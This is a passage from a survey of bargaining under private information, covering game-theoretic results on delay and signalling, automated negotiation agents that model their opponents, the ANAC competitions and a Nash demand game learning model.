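The conjecture also depends on what the two sides are uncertain about. Suppose half of all used cars are bad, worth nothing to their owners and 2,000 dollars to a buyer, and half are good, worth 6,000 to their owners and 7,000 to a buyer. Only the owner knows whether a car is good, and the buyer makes the offers. An average car is worth 4,500 to the buyer, less than the 6,000 that the owner of a good one needs. A theorem by Deneckere and Liang, which Ausubel and colleagues report, implies that delay then persists even when offers follow one another almost instantly. Three quarters of the owners of bad cars sell at once for 667 dollars. The remaining owners sell for 6,000, but only after delay has removed eight ninths of the deal's value, which would take 22 years at 10 percent interest.

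The proposer can do better when the parties are negotiating over something other than a price. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study a proposer, such as a legislature, that needs the consent of a veto player. Suppose the current policy is 0, the proposer wants 100, and the veto player's ideal is either 40 or 70. The proposer can first offer slightly less than 40. A veto player whose ideal is 40 accepts, while one whose ideal is 70 prefers to wait for 100. After a refusal, the proposer can rule out 40 and has no reason to moderate its demand, so it can credibly insist on 100. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. A seller can't do the same by starting with a low price, because every buyer prefers a low price to a high one.

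If only the buyer makes offers, it offers the seller's cost, the seller accepts, and no surplus is lost. If the two sides alternate, the buyer's turns may change little. Ausubel and Deneckere found that, under stationary strategies and some further restrictions, a buyer with a private limit makes no serious offers when rounds are short enough, so it conveys information only through its refusals. A serious offer, meaning one the seller might accept, would reveal a high limit, and the seller would then claim about half of it. A buyer who makes only offers that are sure to be rejected is soon offered a much lower price. In the uniform example, the buyer makes no serious offers at any discount factor above 0.839, which corresponds to rounds of up to 21 months at 10 percent interest.

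### Delay as evidence of a strong position

Once the seller's limit is private too, the buyer learns from the seller's offers, and the seller has a reason to make its costs look high. Claiming high costs isn't enough, but a willingness to wait is harder to fake. Suppose a seller can have 60 dollars now or 75 dollars two rounds later, with a discount factor of 0.75 per round. A seller with a limit of 10 dollars gains 50 now or 36.56 by waiting, so it accepts now. A seller with a limit of 50 dollars gains 10 now or 14.06 by waiting, so it waits. The buyer can tell them apart because delay costs more to the seller with the lower limit.

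Fudenberg and Tirole analysed private limits on both sides in 1983, in a game with two rounds and two possible limits for each player. The game was simple enough for them to find every equilibrium, and they concluded that such games have few, if any, general rules about what benefits each player. A player can even benefit from a higher cost of delay.

Cramton's model has no last round, only the seller makes offers, and each side's limit can fall anywhere in a continuous range. In the equilibrium Cramton constructs, sellers with low limits open with prices that reveal their exact limits. Sellers with high limits open with a price that no buyer would accept, to show that they are willing to wait. In one example, the seller's limit is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the buyer's from 0.5 to 1.5, and the discount factor is 0.75. Sellers with limits up to 0.52 reveal them in the first round, those between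 0.52 and 0.67 in the second, and those between 0.67 and 0.80 in the third. All sellers have revealed their limits by the end of the fifth round. Most ask more than they would if the buyer knew their limit, because the buyer would take a lower price as a sign of a lower limit.

In this equilibrium, every worthwhile deal eventually happens, because neither player gives up while there may be something to gain. But when both limits run from 0 to 1 and the players are equally patient, delay destroys at least 32 percent of the possible surplus, twice the 16 percent lost in the best equilibrium of the sealed-offer game. Efficiency is therefore at most 68 percent, even though 100 percent of pairs with a zone of agreement reach a deal.

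Ausubel and Deneckere proved in 1992 that when both limits have the same range, the expected amount of trade in this equilibrium shrinks towards zero as the time between offers approaches zero. A seller that reveals the lowest limit faces the problem that Coase described and earns almost nothing, so it has a strong incentive to pose as a seller with a higher limit. Sellers with higher limits can distinguish themselves only by waiting for a very long time.

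The same two economists found other equilibria of the same game that come arbitrarily close to the 84 percent bound in the uniform case. Equilibrium theory therefore allows anything from almost no trade to the best result any procedure could achieve, under the same rules and with nearly instant offers.

Admati and Perry (1987) made delay a clearer signal by letting a player who refuses an offer decide how long to be out of contact. Suppose the seller's cost is 0, the buyer's limit is 100 or 60, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the seller thinks 100 likely enough, it asks 52.63, and a buyer with a limit of 100 accepts. A buyer with a limit of 60 refuses, stays away until the deal has lost a third of its value, and then offers 28.42, which the seller accepts. A shorter absence would tempt a buyer with a limit of 100 to do the same. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the signal works only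 if the buyer really can't be reached. As soon as the buyer leaves, the seller knows the buyer's limit is 60, and both would rather settle at 28.42 immediately.

Strikes offer some evidence on whether real bargainers use delay in this way. The union is the seller of labour, and the firm is a buyer that alone knows how much it can pay. According to Ausubel and colleagues, American strikes lasted about 40 days on average. That may be longer than the theory of falling prices predicts if a union can revise its demand every day. Strikes might last this long because their costs are low until the firm's inventories run out, or because the firm holds out to prove that it can't pay more. In either case, longer strikes should end in lower wages. McConnell (1989) found that wages in the United States fell by 3 percent per 100 days of strike, but Card (1990) found no significant relationship.

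### Unexpected offers and the search for equilibria

Much of this range of outcomes comes from a gap in Bayes' rule. A player can use the rule to update its beliefs about the other side after any offer that had a positive probability of being made. If the offer had zero probability, the rule would require dividing by zero, so the player may believe almost anything about whoever made it. Those beliefs determine how the player would respond, and therefore whether the other side would gain by making the offer.

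*Bilateral Bargaining with One-Sided Two-Type Uncertainty*, by An, Gatti and Lesser, gives an example in which the seller's limit is 10 and the buyer knows it. The buyer's limit is 100 with probability 70 percent and 60 with probability 30 percent. The buyer makes an offer, and the seller accepts it or makes a counteroffer. If the seller makes a counteroffer, the buyer accepts it or leaves. Each step multiplies gains by 0.6.

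If the seller has learned nothing from the buyer's offer, its best counteroffer is 100, which has an expected gain of 63, compared with a certain gain of 50 from asking 60. Because the 63 would come one step later, it is worth only 37.80 now, so the seller accepts any offer of at least 47.80. In a *pooling* equilibrium, both kinds of buyer offer 47.80, and the seller accepts. There is also a *separating* equilibrium, in which a buyer with a limit of 100 offers 64 and the seller accepts. A buyer with a limit of 60 offers 10, the seller refuses and asks 60, and the buyer pays it.

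An offer of 47.80 succeeds in the pooling equilibrium but fails in the separating one. Nobody is supposed to make that offer in the separating equilibrium, so the seller can assume it comes from a buyer with a limit of 100 and respond by asking 100. An and colleagues use this assumption, known as an optimistic conjecture, after every unexpected offer. Cramton uses a similar one, in which a surprised buyer leans towards thinking the seller's limit is low. The seller's expected gain is 37.80 in the pooling equilibrium and 46.80 in the separating one, while either buyer does better in the pooling equilibrium. Theorists have proposed many rules for judging which beliefs are reasonable, but Ausubel and colleagues report that these rules lead to different predictions.

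Private limits also make it harder to program an agent to play an equilibrium. When the limits are known and there is a deadline, the agent can use backward induction, working out the best move in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on. But if the buyer's limit is private, the best move in each round depends on what the seller believes by then. Those beliefs depend on what the buyer would have done in earlier rounds, which an agent working backwards hasn't yet worked out.

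An and colleagues avoid this problem by listing every possible pattern of revelation. Each pattern is fully described by the round in which the two kinds of buyer first make different offers, if they ever do, because from then on the seller knows the buyer's limit and ordinary backward induction solves the rest. For each such round, the algorithm works out the best offers and checks whether either kind of buyer would gain by imitating the other. The number of calculations grows only with the square of the number of rounds.

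Adding two steps to the example gives the algorithm three patterns to check, depending on when a buyer with a limit of 60 and one with a limit of 100 first make different offers. If their offers never differ, the opening offer is 38.73. If they first differ on the buyer's second turn, it is 41.97. Both patterns are equilibria. The algorithm rejects the third pattern, in which the offers differ from the start, because the buyer with a limit of 60 would gain by imitating the one with a limit of 100.

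Sometimes the algorithm rejects every candidate solution. In the original short game, suppose the lower limit is 30 instead of 60. The two kinds of buyer can't both offer 47.80, because the one with a limit of 30 can't afford it. If they make different offers, a buyer with a limit of 100 would gain 36 by offering 64, but it could gain the equivalent of 42 by pretending to be the other kind and paying 30 one step later. Any equilibrium must therefore involve players who choose between offers at random, and the algorithm doesn't look for such equilibria.

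Finding an equilibrium gets much harder when the buyer has more than two possible limits, since each offer or refusal may rule out some of them and leave several others. An, Gatti and Lesser (2012), in *Bilateral bargaining with one-sided uncertain reserve prices*, shorten the search by proving that buyers with higher limits always accept first. A refusal can then divide nine possible limits in at most nine ways, instead of 512. These divisions still multiply from round to round, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the length of the bargaining. In tests with up to nine limits and a deadline of 14, the average computing time was under 30 seconds, and 99.7 percent of the games had at least one equilibrium without random choices.

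An and colleagues show that one of the faster methods, by Fatima and colleagues, can give wrong answers. It works backwards using the seller's initial beliefs throughout and adjusts the beliefs afterwards. In a test case with two issues, a buyer facing the resulting strategies could gain by refusing the seller's first offer and imitating a buyer with different priorities.

Knowing every equilibrium isn't enough for an agent to interpret a refusal. In one of the 2012 examples, the buyer's limit is 100, 60 or 50, and the seller opens at 49.20 in both equilibria. Only a buyer with a limit of 50 refuses in the first equilibrium, but a buyer with a limit of 60 also refuses in the second. The algorithm also requires the seller's limit, both discount factors, both deadlines and the probabilities of the buyer's possible limits to be common knowledge, which is far more than a seller of second-hand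 goods would normally know.

### A mediator who hides the offers

Since offers reveal so much, concealing them may help. A bargainer who concedes openly gives up part of the surplus and also shows the other side that it can be persuaded to concede. John Dunlop, a former US Secretary of Labor, observed that near the end of a negotiation any move may suggest a willingness to go all the way to the other side's position. A mediator can prevent this by obtaining each side's consent to a settlement separately, and then telling both that they have an agreement.

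Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics (2003) model this practice in *Mediation*. Both sides have private limits and can agree only on certain prices, say 45, 55 and 65 dollars. They send their offers to a mediator, who stays silent until the offers are compatible and then announces the deal. If the seller comes down from 65 to 55 while the buyer stays at 45, the buyer isn't told, but they trade if the buyer later goes up to 55. Players may improve their offers at any time but can't withdraw them. Without that rule, each would keep making brief concessions to test whether the other was currently offering a compromise.

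When offers are hidden, a player can observe only that there is no deal yet, so it never has to interpret an unexpected offer. It gradually concludes that the other side isn't one of the types with the most to gain from a deal, since those types concede soonest. Hiding the offers makes the game simple enough for Jarque and colleagues to describe its equilibria almost completely.

There is always an equilibrium in which the players ignore the chance to compromise and each insists on its favourite price until one of them gives in entirely. Theorists call this a war of attrition. If few enough players have limits that rule out any concession, there is also an equilibrium in which they can settle at any of the available prices. Ponsatí had studied the same kind of bargaining face to face, with three possible prices. When players based their decisions only on the current offers and beliefs, the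 result was the same as in a war of attrition. The compromise price became useful only under more complicated strategies, which required periods in which nobody conceded.

Jarque and colleagues calculated the total surplus when both limits are evenly spread over the same range. The war of attrition was the least efficient equilibrium, but among the others, efficiency fell as the players used more compromise prices. Additional prices let more pairs eventually reach a deal, so the loss must come from the added delay.

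## Algorithms that model the opponent, tested in simulation

A bargainer rarely knows enough about the other side to play an equilibrium strategy, so computer scientists usually write bargaining programs that start with a rough estimate of the opponent, revise it as offers come in, and choose each offer as though the estimate were correct. Most of these programs exchange only offers, so tests of them are tests of indirect negotiation.

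The program may guess the opponent's limit, its deadline, or the rule by which it concedes. Guessing the rule lets the program predict the next offer. In a negotiation over several issues, such as price, delivery date and guarantee, the program can also estimate which of them matter most to the opponent. It has little evidence for any of these guesses. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, say that a negotiation usually lasts about 5 to 30 moves and that a single offer carries little information.

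### Estimating the limit with Bayes' rule

In *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, Zeng and Sycara (1998) built a bargaining program, Bazaar, that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the opponent's limit. For each limit the opponent might have, the program needs a prior probability and a likelihood, which is the chance that an opponent with that limit would make the offer just received. The likelihoods come from experience of the trade. In their example, the buyer believes sellers usually ask about 17 percent more than their limit.

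Suppose the bicycle's buyer, whose own limit is 70 dollars, thinks the seller's limit is 40, 50 or 60, each with probability one third. The expected limit is then 50. The seller asks 70. That is about 17 percent above 60, but 75 percent above 40, so the buyer sets the likelihood of this ask at 0.6 for a limit of 60, 0.3 for a limit of 50 and 0.1 for a limit of 40. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Because the priors are equal and these likelihoods already add up to one, the new probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

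expected limit = 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 55.

In Zeng and Sycara's illustration, the buyer always offers what it currently expects the seller's limit to be, so here it would raise its offer from 50 to 55.

Suppose the seller's limit is really 40 and the seller knows how the buyer reasons. It concedes a dollar at a time, asking 70, then 69, then 68. If the buyer applies the same likelihoods to every ask, its estimate rises from 55 to 57.61 and then to 58.81. Conceding slowly gets the seller a price of 58.81, and so 18.81 of the 30 dollars in surplus, compared with 10 from a deal at 50.

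The buyer calculates correctly but from the wrong likelihoods. It treats the three asks as independent evidence, when all of them follow from one decision to concede slowly. It also assumes that a seller with a limit of 40 would seldom ask 70, although such a seller has good reason to ask 70 if the buyer will then infer a higher limit. If the buyer had given the first ask a likelihood of 0.6 under a limit of 40 as well, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and its estimate would have stayed at 50.

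Zeng and Sycara prove that in the long run a Bayesian learner does at least as well as a player who does not learn. The proof requires the learner's initial beliefs to allow for the strategy its opponent actually uses. The buyer above would not meet this condition if the seller bluffed, because its model does not include bluffing. They accept that real negotiations rarely meet the condition, and that bargaining may end long before the beliefs become accurate.

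They therefore also ran simulations, with 500 random pairs of limits in each set-up. The sellers' limits lay between 0 and 49 and the buyers' between 50 and 100, so every pair had a zone of possible agreement. Agents without a model changed their offer by 1.5 percent a round and accepted any price within their own limit. The joint score in the table is the product of the two sides' shares of the surplus, so it is highest, at 0.25, when they split the surplus equally. The third column shows the split that would produce that score.

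| Who models the opponent | Joint score | Equivalent split | Proposals exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.22 | 67 : 33 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 76 : 24 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 82 : 18 | 28 |

A price only divides the surplus, so the higher joint score when both agents modelled their opponent reflects a more even split, not a larger total gain. These pairs also saved about ten proposals per deal. The joint score was lowest when only the buyer had a model, because the buyer took a larger share.

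### Rules of concession

Many bargaining programs do not model anyone and simply follow a schedule. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, set out the rules that later simulations have used most. They designed them for software agents that would arrange services among the departments of British Telecom, where an agent might not know whether any agreement was possible. In the simplest version, a seller with a deadline *T* asks the following price in round *t*:

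ask = opening price − (opening price − limit) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*).

A seller following this rule reaches its limit at the deadline, and *β* determines how early it gets close. If *β* is below 1, the seller concedes little until just before the deadline, which negotiators call a Boulware tactic. A seller with *β* above 1, known as a Conceder, makes most of its concessions early. The table shows the asking prices of a seller who opens at 90 and has a limit of 40 and a deadline in round ten.

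| Rule | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware, *β* = 0.2 | 89.98 | 88.44 | 60.48 | 40 |
| Linear, *β* = 1 | 80.00 | 65.00 | 45.00 | 40 |
| Conceder, *β* = 5 | 53.76 | 46.47 | 41.04 | 40 |

A buyer who knows the rule and the deadline can calculate the seller's limit from two asks. If a linear seller asks 90 and then 85 a round later, its limit is 40. The Boulware seller's limit is much harder to infer. In round five, it asks 88.44 if its limit is 40 and 89.06 if its limit is 60, whereas a linear seller would ask 65 or 75. A Boulware seller with a limit of 60 and a *β* of 0.25 would ask 88.13, less than the one with a limit of 40, so a buyer who is even slightly unsure of *β* has learned almost nothing about the limit by the halfway point.

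Other rules in the same family depend on something besides time. An agent can concede faster as a resource runs out, such as the number of other parties still willing to deal with it. It can also imitate its opponent. If the buyer raises its bid from 30 to 33, a seller using relative tit-for-tat multiplies its own ask by 30/33, lowering it from 90 to 81.82, while a seller that matches the absolute change lowers its ask to 87. Faratin and colleagues sometimes add a small random amount to help two imitators get unstuck. An agent can also take a weighted average of its rules. If the time-based rule gives 88, imitation gives 82 and the time-based rule has three times the weight, the agent asks 86.50. It can shift the weights as the deadline approaches.

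Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2004), in *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation*, work out how an agent should best respond to this type of opponent when it has only probabilities for the opponent's limit and deadline. They assume that each side will offer its limit by its deadline, because any deal is better than none. In the simplest case, the buyer knows the seller's limit but not its deadline. A buyer who is certain to have the later deadline never needs to offer more than that limit. If delay costs the buyer money, the buyer should offer the seller's limit almost at once and stay there. If the buyer gains from delay, it should wait, but every extra round increases the risk that the seller has already left. A buyer whose deadline comes first must be ready to pay up to its own limit. The bicycle could therefore sell for anything from 40 to 70 depending on whose deadline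 comes first, and a buyer who estimates the seller's limit exactly could still lose the deal by misjudging the deadline.

*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) describes attempts to learn about an opponent from its offers. Researchers have adapted Zeng and Sycara's method to estimate deadlines, and have trained neural networks to predict how fast an opponent will concede. The networks predict well if the opponent is known to follow a time-based schedule.

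### Preferences over several issues

When a negotiation covers more than one issue, a model of the opponent can help an agent find trades that benefit both sides, as well as shift money from one side to the other. Suppose the seller wants the bicycle out of the hall this week and the buyer cares mainly about price. Both can gain if the buyer collects it today for less. To find such trades, an agent must know what the other side cares about.

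Hindriks and Tykhonov estimate this from offers alone. They assume that an opponent scores each issue separately and adds up the scores, giving more weight to some issues than to others. Their program considers every possible ranking of the issues by importance. For each issue, it also considers whether the opponent wants as much as possible, as little as possible, or some amount in between. To judge which combination is right, the program needs a figure for how much each offer is worth to the opponent making it. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent opens with its ideal deal, which it values at 1, and gives up about 0.05 each round.

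A seller cares about price and early collection, giving a weight of 2/3 to the more important issue and 1/3 to the other. The program predicts that two rounds after its opening offer, the seller will propose a deal worth about 0.90 to itself. The seller still asks its top price but now offers a later collection date, which it values 70 percent as much as the earliest one. This deal is worth 0.90 to a seller who cares more about price and 0.80 to one who cares more about the date, so the offer is evidence that price matters more. If the program assumes a typical prediction error of 0.1, the probability that price matters more rises from 50 to 62 percent. With an assumed error of 0.05, it rises to 88 percent. Assuming a smaller error speeds up learning, but it also makes the program more confident in a wrong answer when the opponent doesn't concede as expected.

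The agent uses the result to choose among deals that are equally valuable to it, offering the one that should be most valuable to its opponent. It lowers its target only when it can't improve the offer for the opponent in this way.

In one test, a dealer and a buyer negotiated over four issues with 810,000 possible outcomes. The buyer always used the Trade-off strategy, and only the dealer's strategy changed.

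| Dealer's strategy | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model of the buyer | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Trade-off: makes offers similar to the buyer's, treats all issues as equally important | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ABMP: considers only its own preferences | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Compared with ABMP, the model raised the dealer's utility by 30 percent and the buyer's by 36 percent. Trade-off achieved nearly as much using public knowledge of which values resemble each other, so most of the gain did not depend on learning the buyer's priorities. Learning them raised the dealer's utility by 0.05 and lowered the buyer's by 0.01. Learning priorities mattered more in a job negotiation where both sides wanted the same outcome on one of the five issues. Only the Bayesian agents came close to the Pareto frontier in that negotiation, the set of deals that neither side could improve for itself without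 hurting the other.

The full method becomes unworkable as the number of issues grows. Five issues with ten possible shapes each give 12 million combinations to update after every offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster version learns each weight and each shape separately, which reduces this to about 100 probabilities. On a labour dispute with ten issues and more than seven million outcomes, the faster version did about as well as Trade-off and reached a slightly better agreement. Without prior knowledge of the domain, it also made some offers that were worse for both sides than its earlier ones. All these opponents conceded roughly as the model assumed. If an opponent made offers at random, the probabilities would stay nearly equal, and Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that the agent could then hold firm and wait for an acceptable offer.

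Frequency counting is a simpler way to learn preferences. The program counts how often each value appears in the opponent's offers and how often the opponent changes its position on each issue. If a seller names the same price in five offers out of six but a different collection date nearly every time, the program infers that the seller cares about the price and not much about the date. The method assumes that the opponent gives way first on what it values least, but it assumes nothing about how fast the opponent concedes. (Players of the Nash demand game can also learn by counting, but they count how the opponent's demand changes from one round to the next.) Counting can't reveal the opponent's limit, and it is of little use when price is the only issue, since a seller is already known to want a higher price. Language models can also infer priorities from what an opponent writes.

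### Models drawn from earlier opponents

An agent that meets each opponent only once can still learn from other people's negotiations. In *Human-Agent Decision-making*, Kraus (2016) reviews agents of this kind that her group tested against people, and explains why the group stopped using pure equilibrium strategies. One of the group's first agents followed an equilibrium strategy in a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. It never compromised, because the equilibrium agreement didn't change over time. The people negotiating with it became frustrated, and the talks often ended without a deal.

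The next design, QOAgent, assumes that its opponent is one of a few types, each with known preferences, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which. It looks for offers that are good for itself and reasonable for the other side, rather than maximising its expected gain. Kraus's group tested it in two scenarios, a job interview and talks between England and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty. It scored higher than its human counterparts, but the difference was statistically significant only when it played England or the job candidate.

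KBAgent adds a database of past negotiations between other people. From a fairly small number of records, it estimates how likely people in a given role are to accept a proposal and what they are likely to propose. It scored higher than QOAgent, and significantly higher than people in both roles. Because the model describes a population rather than the individual opponent, it works from the first offer, before the opponent has revealed anything.

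A similar comparison used what Kraus calls revelation games, in which two players may disclose private information before two rounds of offers. Her group's learning agent, SIGAL, used data on earlier players to predict how people would respond. It outperformed people, who outperformed the equilibrium agents. In the last round, the equilibrium agents followed theory and proposed to keep nearly everything for themselves, and people usually refused. These agents modeled their opponents' preferences correctly but mispredicted how people would act on them.

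KBAgent's advantage depended on how people communicated with it. Its scores were relatively low when the group let people type freely and added a module to translate their messages. People in a chat settle one issue at a time, while KBAgent proposed complete packages. A revised agent, NegoChat, negotiated issue by issue and earned significantly more in less time, though its gain came partly from lower scores for its human partners.

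### Models of the other side's model

The slowly conceding seller succeeded because it had a model of how the buyer was modeling it. A buyer who takes an ask of 70 at face value raises its estimate of the seller's limit from 50 to 55. A seller who foresees this asks 70 even though its limit is 40. A buyer who foresees the bluff leaves its estimate at 50, and the seller may then look for another way to mislead it. Zeng and Sycara call this the outguessing regress. Equilibrium theory resolves it with strategies that are best replies to each other. Bazaar does not model the opponent's reasoning, which stops the regress and keeps the calculation simple but leaves the program open to bluffs.

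Recursive models reason about the opponent to a chosen depth. A zero-order agent learns only from what its opponent does. A first-order agent also imagines what it would do in the opponent's place, and a second-order agent assumes that the opponent is doing the same. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017) compared these agents in Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade coloured chips without knowing each other's goals. First-order reasoning gave little advantage, but second-order reasoning helped a great deal because an agent could choose its offers partly to signal its own interests. This was useful in a game with several possible trades. When only the price is at stake, a seller has less reason to reveal its interests, and a deeper model mainly helps it to bluff or to see through bluffs.

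### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program plays thousands of games and gradually favours the actions that have earned the most. It may never explicitly estimate the opponent's limit, because what it learns about opponents affects only its choice of moves.

Chang trained one neural network to decide when to accept and another to choose offers. The networks played against themselves, tit-for-tat agents and agents that conceded on a schedule. They learned to exploit the agents that followed a schedule, with an efficiency of up to 80 percent for the acceptance network and up to 90 percent for the offer network. Against more complex opponents that reacted to their behaviour, they learned to cooperate, and in some cases they obtained fairer divisions by making threats that a rational player would not carry out.

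In *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022) combine this approach with familiar tactics. Their agent learns when to use a Boulware schedule, vary the opponent's last offer, or choose a deal using an estimate of the opponent's preferences. It begins by copying the decisions of existing strategies, which shortens the training. It got better results, both for itself and for the two sides together, than a range of past competition entrants, including AgreeableAgent2018, which models its opponents by frequency counting. But the agent is trained in simulation, where the reward for accepting a deal depends on the opponent's true preferences, which a real opponent would not reveal. Bagga and colleagues point out that an agent usually needs many negotiations with the same opponent before reinforcement learning works, which makes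 the method a poor fit for a single negotiation with a new opponent.

### A tournament with only the limit hidden

An opponent model's usefulness depends on the opponents it faces, so researchers compare bargaining programs in tournaments. The best known is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which started in 2010 with seven entrants. Its main league in 2024 came unusually close to testing only how well agents estimate an opponent's limit. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2025) reports that each agent could see its opponent's preferences over every outcome, and only the opponent's value for walking away was secret. Agents made alternating offers for between 10 and 10,000 rounds, with no penalty for delay. Each entrant played against every other.

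The 21 teams tried most of the methods described above. CARCAgent fitted curves to the opponent's offers, NayesianNice used Bayesian learning, and AgentRenting2024 used a neural network. The winner, Shochan, scored 0.4051, ahead of UOAgent at 0.4038 and AgentRenting2024 at 0.3939. Shochan's deals also came closest to a standard definition of a fair outcome.

Most entrants waited until the last moment to concede. Delay carried no penalty, and it also deprived the opponent of evidence, just as the Boulware seller's asks of 89.98 and 88.44 give almost no information about its limit. If both agents wait, even a good estimator has little evidence to use until the final rounds. Shochan also adapted to its opponent, but it stood out by considering the type of problem. Where a concession would help the opponent more than it hurt Shochan, it conceded gradually and looked for common ground. Aydoğan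 and colleagues report the agents' scores but not the accuracy of their estimates, so the ranking reflects each agent's bidding rule as well as its model. A cleaner test would keep the bidding rule fixed and change only the estimator.

In the competition's other league, agents managed factories, buying materials and selling products through many negotiations at once. Several entrants modelled their opponents, but the winners of both tracks ignored their opponents' behaviour. CautiousOneShotAgent won the simpler track by choosing whichever combination of offers came closest to the quantity it needed. It scored 1.088, while DistRedistAgent and EpsilonGreedyAgent, which both considered opponent models, shared third place with 1.080. A factory that can turn to several other traders gains less from knowing any one of them well, and it is penalised for buying too much or too little.

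The organisers planned for agents in the main league to negotiate with several opponents in turn and earn a reward for the combination of deals. ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) records that RUFL and SAC Agent shared first place in the 2025 round. The rankings changed considerably between stages. UFunATAgent was eleventh of the twelve finalists in qualifying but third in the final. An agent's rank in one such event is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against other opponents.

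### When the other side would rather not bargain

An example shows how much a better model can be worth, and to whom. As before, a seller with a limit of 40 dollars can name only one price to a buyer whose limit is evenly spread from 50 to 110. Every such pair can gain from a deal, by 40 dollars on average. The table compares a seller who knows only this range with one who also knows from a model whether the buyer's limit is above or below 80, and with one who knows the limit exactly.

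| What the seller knows | Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range | 75 | 58% | 20.4 | 10.2 | 77% |
| Above or below 80 | 80 or 60 | 83% | 26.7 | 10.8 | 94% |
| The exact limit | the buyer's limit | 100% | 40.0 | 0 | 100% |

A rough model helps both sides here, because the seller stops asking 75 from buyers who could never pay it. With a perfect model, the two sides realize all the available surplus, but the seller gets all of it. A buyer who expected to face such a seller would have no reason to negotiate, let alone bid honestly.

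Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2018) warn in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* that an agent that models its opponents may bargain only to collect data. A dealer with no intention of selling could haggle with a customer for an hour to get a good estimate of what the customer would pay next time. People without models of their own might then stop using the system.

Their remedy changes the protocol in three ways:

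- Before bargaining starts, both sides tell a trusted third party their limits, and the third party lets them proceed only if a deal is possible.
- The number of offers is capped, and the third party passes on each pair of offers simultaneously, so that neither side gains by moving last.
- If the sides still fail to agree, the sale goes ahead on the worst terms each has declared acceptable.

If the bicycle negotiation failed, the buyer would pay 70, the seller would receive 40 and the community would keep the other 30. The buyer and seller would both prefer almost any agreement to that. The rule also discourages a curious buyer from claiming a high limit only to reach more sellers, since it might have to pay what it claimed.

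Buron and colleagues simulated three types of agent, with 10,000 random draws for each experiment. Uncurious agents cared only about the price. Curious agents also valued what they learned from the offers they received, and secretive agents disliked revealing anything through their own offers. With all three changes, the average welfare of uncurious agents quadrupled and that of curious agents fell by about a sixth. Secretive agents gained on average, whereas they had lost under ordinary bargaining. A cap of 500 messages had little effect by itself, though it helped curious agents when they faced secretive ones, because more negotiations ended in refusal and the curious agents kept what they had learned.

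Part of the improvement comes from averaging. Uncurious agents gain nothing from a negotiation in which no deal is possible, so screening out pairs that cannot reach a deal raises these agents' average gain without making any pair better off. Buron and colleagues chose the formula that sets how much agents value information, and the simulation does not test whether strong modelling drives anyone away.

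The protocol also lets a buyer bluff by understating its limit before bargaining begins, as Buron and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a buyer with a limit of 70 can declare 50. The third party will then introduce it only to sellers with limits of 50 or less, and the buyer pays just 50 even if the bargaining fails. But if the available seller's limit is 55, the two never meet and lose a deal worth 15. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a protocol can't remove this temptation without some other drawback.

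## A model of indirect negotiation in the Nash demand game

Most of the bargaining programs described so far estimate what the other side wants and choose their offers accordingly. Guy and colleagues designed players that also lose points whenever the two sides' demands don't add up to the sum available. Two such players divide the same sum repeatedly and learn from experience how the other responds. In simulations, pairs that had played practice rounds made compatible demands 97.5 percent of the time on average. That rate is high for bargaining without talk, but the paper's formulas don't explain some of its results, and the game is easier than haggling over a price.

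The model grew out of work on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In *Adaptive Proposer for Ultimatum Game*, Hůla, Ruman and Kárný (2016) designed a proposer that uses Bayes' rule to learn how the responder reacts and plans its offers accordingly. A 2017 forerunner of the model applied indirect negotiation to a modified ultimatum game. According to Guy and colleagues, it assumed that a player already knew how its opponent would behave. Their later model, published in 2022 and posted online in 2024, drops this assumption and uses the demand game, where both players have the same role.

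### What a player knows and learns

The players have 10 Czech crowns to divide in each of 60 rounds, under the usual rules of the demand game. Each player demands a whole number of crowns from 1 to 9.

A player bases its next demand on its own last demand and its opponent's. Each player has nine possible demands, so there are 81 possible pairs. For each pair, the player keeps nine counts, one for each demand the opponent might make next, and adds one to the matching count each time it sees a response. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. The player estimates the probability of a response by dividing that response's count by the total for the pair.

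Suppose every count starts at 1, which is a uniform prior. After rounds in which both players demanded 5, the opponent has demanded 5 three times and 6 once. The player then puts the chance of another 5 at 4/13, or 31 percent, the chance of a 6 at 15 percent, and the chance of each other demand at 8 percent. With 81 pairs and nine responses, the player has 729 counts but at most 60 observations, so it can learn only about the few pairs that come up often.

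The player then plans ten rounds ahead by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the tenth round to find the demand with the highest expected total reward. Looking ahead matters because a demand affects the opponent's later demands as well as the current payment.

The rule-based opponent in two of the tests shows how. Guy and colleagues based it on experiments with people, and its rule is simpler than it looks in print. If the last demands were *a* for the player and *b* for the opponent, the opponent usually aims next at

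10*b*/(*a* + *b*),

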